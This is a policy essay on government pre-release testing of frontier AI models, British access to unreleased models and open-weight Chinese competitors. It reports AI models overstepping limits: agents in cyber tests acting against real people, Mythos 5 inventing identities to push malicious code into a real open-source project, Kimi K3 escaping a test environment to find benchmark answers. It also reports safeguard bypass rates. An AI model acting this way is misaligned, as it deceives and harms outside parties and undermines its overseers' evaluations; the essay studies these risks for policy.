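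That plausibly explains the marketing. But training a model takes time, so Z.ai and Rio must have had theirs nearly ready before the Commerce Department sent its letter. The launches show that competitors saw an opportunity, but they don't show that customers were leaving.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, look more like evidence of switching. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But they published on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so the order can explain very little of that rise. Price probably explains more, since they describe the Chinese models as available at a fraction of the price.

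National projects are also weak evidence of switching away from American models. Singapore's national model builds on Qwen, and in Britain a coalition that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK has announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". But projects of this size take months to arrange, and the British model has only been announced. The best evidence would be a count of governments and large companies that dropped American models after June, but RUSI notes that the developers don't publish data on their customers worldwide. The harm to trust is well documented, but switching is still mostly a prediction.

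A government that switched would get a model that Washington cannot take away, but its cyber defenders would be working with tools about half a year behind closed models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The government's testers would also still need access to the American models that its citizens and its attackers might be using.

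### Britain's access before September

AISI's access began at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where developers agreed to government testing. But according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a parliamentary committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

Access later became much deeper, at least with Anthropic. In September 2025 the company said government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that the researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

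When Anthropic held back the original Mythos in April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only non-American body to receive it for safety evaluation, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The institute published an evaluation within a week. It later received a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks for practising cyberattacks. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called such early access "really, really unique" and said that only Britain and the United States had it, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

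### Why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released an upgraded model in September in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, but with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and access limited to vetted users. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) gives the launch date as 1 September and reports fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

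AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before the launch. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. The company said that only American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners "as quickly as possible". AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but Fable's safeguards block some of the tasks cyber or biology testers would want to run.

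Washington may not have been the only cause. In July, AI agents in AISI's cyber tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. Ticong reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. After the incidents, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

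The July incident would explain why AISI lost only Anthropic's model at first. Around the time of the Mythos launch, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. It had also tested Mythos 5 while Anthropic restricted that model to selected American organisations. But Anthropic's statement about working with the US government suggests that officials had a say in who got Mythos 5.1. Both causes may have played a part, and neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly confirmed the explanation.

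What Britain should do depends on which cause mattered more. Better security at AISI would remove much of the problem if the incident was the main cause, but might change nothing if Washington was.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Britain's AISI could not check this improvement before the launch, though a test would have been useful.

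### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

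According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a senior administration official told Politico that the White House made the request because it wanted American systems to be secure before developers shared the models with partners. In remarks that Stan quotes, the official also pointed out that the developers are American and described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model.

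The claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers went first both times. On that interpretation, the White House was asking only about the order of testing. But if American officials use their full 30 days and the developer launches the next day, British testers who wait their turn get the model after the public does.

Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute (AISI), acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model, but it kept publishing. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. On 1 October AISI described how it had tightened the security of its own evaluations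 and what it still had to do, which any developer worried about the July incident would have wanted to know.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the newspaper reported that Narayan had lobbied behind the scenes and that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

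Narayan may deserve the credit, but the timing also helped him. Reuters took the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. A British minister who made the same request in June might have failed.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic have worked on related problems since then. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), published on 23 October, notes that Anthropic had done its own analysis of the July events. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes rerunning the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked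 directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. American officials presumably want to know about those results too.

It is less clear which unreleased models AISI has tested since 11 October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded schemes through which organisations can apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity and biomedical work. These schemes cover use after release, so they don't give government testers early access.

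### How much the reversal is worth

On an optimistic reading, a close ally can get its access back within weeks. Britain regained it 17 days after the request became public, apparently without giving anything up. The day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan was due to argue in London that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, so the government had evidently not promised to keep quiet about regulation.

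The events of June add little support for this reading. The ban on Fable 5 also ended in under three weeks, but Anthropic negotiated its end with the Commerce Department, and there is no sign that allied governments had much influence.

A 17-day interruption could also cover an entire pre-release test, since some of AISI's earlier tests lasted eight days or less. The Telegraph's report came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Restoring access in October could not give AISI another chance to find problems in the model before its release.

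On a pessimistic reading, officials who grant access at their discretion can withdraw it the same way. The White House has published neither the September request nor the terms of the reversal, so outsiders cannot tell what would lead it to repeat the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They want AISI to put more effort into other work, such as research on how to verify what AI developers are doing.

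The two readings are compatible. If Britain lost access again, it would probably regain it, but it can't know that it will have access in the fortnight before a given launch. That uncertainty matters more for a government planning a matched review.

### What would make access dependable

British testers could be unable to get a model because the developer prefers not to share it, because US officials informally ask the developer not to, or because the Commerce Department forbids it. The possible remedies address different obstacles.

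| Remedy | Developer is reluctant | Washington asks informally | Commerce Department forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two governments | Little help | Strong help, while both sides honour it | Some help, if it includes an export authorisation |
| British statute | Strong help | Some help, since the developer can cite a legal duty | Almost none |
| Contract between Britain and the developer | Strong help | Some help | Almost none |

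An agreement between governments would best address September's problem. American testers already work under written memoranda with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the government's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda. London and Washington could sign one that specifies on which day of the American window AISI gets a model, and requires 30 days' notice before either side suspends the arrangement. If the White House had given such notice on 24 September, the suspension would have begun on 24 October, nearly two weeks after it changed its mind.

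Washington would want an exception for emergencies and might interpret it broadly. A later administration could also drop the memorandum. Still, an official who wanted to cut Britain off would have to break a written promise and explain why, which is harder than quietly asking two companies to cut off access.

The memorandum could also deal with formal bans, which no British measure can stop. The Commerce Department could authorise exports of unreleased models to the testing institutes of named allies, for testing only. It could later withdraw the authorisation, but if it published the rule, allies would at least know what was permitted.

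A British statute would help more against a reluctant company. Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation requiring testing before deployment if it seemed useful. The blogger oliritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government should now deliver Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules. With a statute in force, a developer that received an informal American request could reply that British law required it to share the model. But if the Commerce Department issued a formal ban, the developer would have to break one country's law or leave the British market until the two governments settled the dispute, and most developers would leave.

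Compulsion could also make companies less open. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to require access in some cases, but RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to share models with it because it is a regulator. A narrow legal duty would probably leave out much of what Anthropic gave AISI in 2025, such as early safeguards and internal security information. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving AISI the right to test and leaving any penalties to a separate body.

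Contracts would be quicker. Butcher reports that the British government plans to use frontier AI to defend its departments against cyberattacks. The government could choose to buy only from developers that promise to give AISI access to each new model a fixed number of days before release. The same contract could set security rules for the testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by RUSI, recommends limiting how long testers have access, letting each tester see only what the work requires, and setting up a system for reporting incidents. After July, Anthropic would have good reason to insist on such terms, and AISI would benefit from agreed conditions for resuming tests after an accident.

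However, a contract protects access only as far as the developer is willing to resist Washington. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there, and an AI developer could make AISI a similar promise. But a lawsuit can take months, while the American review lasts 30 days. In June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI went along with a limited rollout even though Altman told employees it was "not our preferred long term model". A developer that accepts limits on its own launch is unlikely to fight harder to keep access open for British testers.

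Britain could combine these options. A memorandum and contracts could be in place within months, and a statute could follow if companies started refusing. None would guarantee access, but together they would leave a formal American ban as the main remaining risk. The administration has so far used that power against a model only once.

### Partners without Britain's testers

If Narayan is right that only Britain and the United States get models before release, most other governments have no early access to lose. They rely on what others publish. In Norway, for example, the research centre Simula reviewed Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's technical report on the models and its safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google to judge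 how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. Simula did not test the models. A careful reader can spot a missing test this way but can't tell whether a reported score is right.

CEPA argues that governments don't want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. AISI's published evaluations are the main alternative for models that nobody else outside the United States has tested. When Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1, governments that had never asked for the model also lost their best independent source of information about it.

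These governments can still do a lot of testing after release. They can test a closed model through an ordinary paid account, and an open-weight one on their own computers without anyone's permission. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so a new team doesn't have to start from scratch. But these tests come too late to influence the launch, and an ordinary account usually has the safeguards switched on.

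Most other partners would struggle to repeat Britain's success in October. Japan and the EU have large markets and some skilled testers, so they might win early access of their own. Kenya has an institute in the international testing network but much less to bargain with, and Washington has little reason to negotiate with it separately. A small partner could more realistically seek a share in Britain's access. London could ask for the right to pass a summary of AISI's findings to named governments before release, or invite their specialists to work at the institute. American officials would probably resist both ideas for fear of leaks.

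## What partial alignment would and would not achieve

Suppose the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU match their reviews and China stays outside. Even if Washington guaranteed its allies early access to every American model, none of them could demand to see a Chinese one before its release. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that make formidable models and publish the weights. Some benefits of matching would survive whatever those companies did, but others would last only until one of them caught up.

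### Fewer repeated tests, more flaws found

Partial alignment would save work even without China. Governments already repeat one another's tests, including tests of Chinese models. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking capabilities on 17 September, and Anthropic published another on 29 September. Japan's AI safety institute followed on 30 October, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. By then the model had been available to attackers for two months.

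Britain and the United States did better in July with Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The two institutes reported a single set of results. In a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop the testers from using it for attacks.

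A coalition can therefore measure an outsider's model quickly and warn its own defenders. But Moonshot had no duty to act on the results, and it went on to publish the weights.

Partners that accept each other's test results save work but tend to find fewer flaws. If three teams work independently and each has an even chance of finding a particular weakness, at least one will find it about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If two of them accept the first team's result instead, the chance stays at 50%. Partners could share routine measurements, such as standard hacking benchmarks, and still have several teams attack a model's safeguards.

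### How far behind the uncovered models are

The other benefits depend on how soon models outside the review can match reviewed ones. Most estimates of this lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so this is a fair, though inexact, proxy for comparing China with the United States.

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to score many models on one scale and find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

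The research group Epoch AI has its own index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* lists the findings by date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's separate hacking index to place GLM-5.3.

Government testers rely partly on private tests. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, then tested it on simulated networks. The open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to five months on the short tasks and by nearly seven months on the networks. AISI has less confidence in the second figure because it comes from only a few networks. CAISI made a similar comparison for one Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

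| Estimate | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |

CAISI found the Chinese model closer to the frontier on hacking than in general, while Epoch AI's figures, which cover different models, show a larger lag on hacking than in general. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

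All these estimates use the models' release dates. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer. Three to seven months seems a reasonable working range for late 2026, but one strong new open-weight model could suddenly shorten it.

### Coverage and lag in a worked example

Two quantities are enough for a rough calculation. Let L be the lag, in months, between the release of a reviewed model and the release of an uncovered model that can do the same things. Let c be the share of use that stays with reviewed models after that. Until the uncovered model arrives, everyone who uses the capability uses a reviewed model. If people use it equally in every month, the reviewed share of the first year's use is:

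(L + c × (12 − L)) / 12

An attacker can get an uncovered model for the remaining 12 − L months.

| Coverage (c) | Lag (L) | Reviewed share of first year's use | Months in which attackers can get an uncovered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 months | 55% | 9 |
| 40% | 6 months | 70% | 6 |
| 80% | 3 months | 85% | 9 |
| 80% | 6 months | 90% | 6 |

Coverage matters most for harms that grow with use, such as a model malfunctioning while it handles a company's accounts. Doubling it therefore makes a large difference to ordinary users, but it makes no difference to an attacker, who can pick the model with the weakest safeguards. The lag matters most for this kind of deliberate misuse.

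Both values of c are guesses. The lower one roughly fits OpenRouter, where Chinese open-weight models had about 61% of usage among the top models this year. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, and coverage among banks or ministries is probably higher.

The 30-day review comes before this lag. If the lag is three months, defenders first have the new capability to themselves for a month. For the next three months, attackers can use only the reviewed model and must get past its safeguards. By the time attackers can download a model without effective safeguards, defenders have had about four months to prepare.

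That total holds only if the Chinese developer's progress depends on the American release, perhaps because it trains its model on the American model's answers. If the developer works independently, its model arrives on the same day with or without a review, and defenders have three months in total. The review still gives them a month of exclusive access, but only by delaying everyone else's access.

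A longer review would not keep the capability scarce. If governments held the American model for six months and an independent Chinese developer was three months behind, the Chinese model would reach the public three months before the American one.

### From a head start to a repaired system

After Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April, trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Between four and five months after the Mythos announcement, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos, can build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its account fits what AISI and CAISI found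 with Kimi K3.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that the company fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits more capable models and its engineers' improved techniques for using them. A team that good can fix many bugs in 30 days.

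However, a fix protects users only once it reaches their computers, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe giving the model GLM-5.3 a set of fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. When defenders find more flaws, they also publish more fixes that attackers can use this way, so the head start is useful only if updates go out quickly.

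Many organisations can't move that fast. A hospital that installs updates every 90 days might get nothing from a 30-day head start, while a six-month lag would give it two rounds of updates. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October that strained emergency cyber teams. Lambert thinks the strain may show the system working. It also suggests that there are now too few people to check and install fixes, and a review window would not increase their number.

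Uncovered models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on whether the defender has engineers as capable as Hugging Face's.

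### Why the American framework leaves out open-weight models

The unpublished American framework covers only closed models, and the administration has not publicly said why. The most likely practical reason is that the review is voluntary. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. American companies take part partly to stay on good terms with their government, which matters much less to a company in Beijing.

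That explains the omission of Chinese models but not of American ones. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model about six months behind the frontier. Officials could have asked to test it, as they could with any other American model.

A second explanation is that officials would have limited options after a bad result. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that the government accepted Fable 5 because Anthropic could show that a filter would block dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filters and train away its refusals, so the reviewers' main remedies would be to have the developer remove the dangerous skill or to ask it not to publish the model. The White House may not have wanted to ask that of American companies.

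A political preference may also be behind it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. The administration has considered other ways to deal with Chinese models, such as making American companies that host them liable for security breaches, or putting their developers on a trade blacklist. Those measures would limit use in the United States but wouldn't change what people elsewhere could download.

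Leaving out open-weight models is understandable but leaves a large gap, because nobody can recall weights after release, so a review can prevent harm only before then. A rule limited to state-of-the-art models might miss most open-weight models even if it applied to them, since they trail by months. But the same level of hacking skill is more dangerous in a model without working safeguards, so a sensible threshold would be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

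### Choosing the easiest regulator

A company that faces a strict review in one country might launch in another first. If two members, such as the UK and the US, review the same models for the same 30 days, a developer gains nothing by launching in one before the other. This would matter most for open weights, because a release in one lenient member country would be enough to make a model available everywhere.

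Leaving the group altogether is harder. Frontier developers need enormous numbers of chips, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for the rest of the world. A company could register abroad and keep using American data centres, but the US government would still have power over it. No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved country to escape a review, and a voluntary 30-day process gives developers little reason to.

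A company can avoid the review more easily inside the United States, by publishing the weights of a model that would be reviewed if it were closed. Nothing suggests that Amazon chose open weights for this reason. Still, the framework favours open-weight release, which nobody can reverse, and allies that copied its scope would copy this loophole too. The EU could not easily copy the loophole, because its AI Act also applies to open-weight models with systemic risk.

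### Restraint at Moonshot and Z.ai

Developers outside a review sometimes hold back anyway. Moonshot announced in October that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives results from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

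| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five sixths of its improvement over K3 in place. This was real restraint by Moonshot, and it made the model less appealing to customers who wanted a security tool. But one company's restraint does little to limit attackers while its competitors publish stronger models. An attacker who found K3.1 Pro too weak could download DeepSeek's model instead.

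Removing material from the training data should limit a model for longer than teaching the finished model to refuse, because users can often undo that training. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could still train the missing skill back in.

Moonshot's motives are harder to establish. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fear of AI-powered hacking. The company was also under pressure from Washington, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. In addition, K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. No government review required the cuts, but outside scrutiny may have encouraged them.

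Z.ai delayed its release instead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened safeguards and gave selected security partners controlled access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with those partners. The delay was roughly half as long as an American review window and did not involve the government.

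An observer whom Baptista and Chen quoted saw the delay as a sign that Chinese companies are managing the risks of open weights with more sophistication. The attacks on Firefox and the results of Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards themselves achieved little. Still, a coalition could build on the practice without asking Beijing to sign anything. It could offer Z.ai's partners its test methods, or ask Chinese developers to extend the delay from two weeks to 30 days and include a few foreign defenders.

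### Whether review hands the market to China

David Sacks's warning that a review would let China take the lead is easier to test now that there are figures for both the delay a review would cause and China's lag. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had kept to its schedule, a 30-day delay to Anthropic's release would have cut the American lead to 34 days, and a 90-day delay would have put Moonshot ahead by 26 days.

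On these figures, Sacks's argument was good against the 90-day draft but is much weaker against the 30-day order. It also applies to sequential reviews by three governments, which would take 90 days in total, nearly all of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured in December.

A 30-day review would use up about a third of a three-month lead. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers already test their models before release. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to make a 30-day review mandatory and expects it to run largely in parallel with that testing. But Leicht thinks officials who dislike what they see will be tempted to work slowly to delay the release. A firm deadline would therefore help American competitiveness more than a slightly shorter review period.

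The evidence on adoption suggests that customers care more about price than about a month's delay. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scores close to it. Each run of AISI's network attacks cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Customers pay that difference on every bill, while a review delays each new model only once.

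American companies can compete on price without any change to the review. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as K3.1 Pro, according to Willison. Many people will also pay extra for the best model available. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which closed models keep making new tasks possible, and open models take over each task at a much lower cost once they can do it. Customers who need the newest abilities would wait a month for an American model if nobody else offered them, and the rest may already have switched to open models. Nobody has yet published a comparison of sales before and after a reviewed launch, which would be the most direct test.

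Rasser argues that sudden shutdowns are the greater danger, because customers can plan for a known delay but not for losing a model halfway through a project. A respected certificate might help American sales. Rasser compares it to FedRAMP, the American programme that approves the security of cloud services so that one agency can rely on checks another has already used. Foreign buyers might value a similar approval for AI models, but they would have to trust the government that issued it, and a classified benchmark gives them little basis for that trust.

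### Drawing others in through market access

If approval helps a company sell, a coalition could use that to attract outsiders. Members could agree to buy AI for their own governments only from developers that submit their models for review, and later extend the rule to banks and power companies. This rule would be much milder than the trade bans in the proposal to certify whole jurisdictions, and procurement officials could apply it with existing contracts.

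Partial alignment could affect Chinese companies through the services that host their models. K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary office computer, so most customers pay Moonshot or a cloud company to run it. A cloud company in Frankfurt or Virginia has to follow the law there. If members barred cloud companies from hosting unreviewed models, Moonshot would have a commercial reason to offer its next model for testing before publishing the weights.

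The rule would do little against criminals, who can rent chips elsewhere or run the model on stolen accounts. It would mainly affect c, the share of ordinary use that goes to reviewed models. It could affect attackers only if Chinese developers found the foreign market valuable enough to change what they published for everyone.

The rule would also hurt members, since their companies would lose access to cheap models whose makers refused review. And as long as the American framework exempts open-weight models, the coalition would be asking Moonshot to pass a review that Amazon can skip. Beijing would call that protectionism, with some justification. The United States would have to review its own open-weight models for the offer to look fair.

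Rasser suggests that partners first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and finally align their export controls. The existing testing network could grow to include India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. None of these is a substitute for China, but each new member would enlarge the market that Chinese companies risk losing.

Countries in the middle might prefer to build their own models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they pool their chips, data and researchers to reach the frontier together. Such a project could join the review from the start, which would be simpler than persuading an established company to join. The paper also predicted that security agencies would press frontier states to stop the release of powerful open-weight models. A year later, the United States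 has exempted those models from its review, and the clearest restraint has come from two Chinese companies.

### Risks that arise before release

Even if China joined and every developer submitted every model, a review before release would still begin after some of the dangers had arisen. According to Leicht, the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July was internal, so it did harm without being released to customers. If a company uses an unreleased model with a hidden fault to build its next one, the fault could pass to the new model or weaken the company's security well before officials see either model.

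Governments would have to start the review period at a model's first internal use to catch this, and they would need a way to know when that happened. The SAFE AI Act would give the United States one way by putting government evaluators inside the companies. An international version would put foreign officials inside OpenAI or Moonshot, and neither the US nor the Chinese government seems close to accepting that.

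A thief who copies a model's weights gets its capability at once, so the lag in the worked example falls to zero. The stolen copy doesn't include filters that run on the developer's servers, and the thief can train it to stop refusing requests. If the theft happens on day 10 of the review, the developer will not have released the model, officials will not have finished testing it, and most hospitals and banks will not have begun to repair their systems. A good test result would make no difference, because officials would have tested the model with safeguards that the stolen copy lacks.

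Matching a review abroad can make theft of model weights slightly more likely if it adds testing sites. Partners could limit the number of sites and, before any review starts, require the developer to show how it protects the weights. That requirement would be worth having even for models that are never released to the public.
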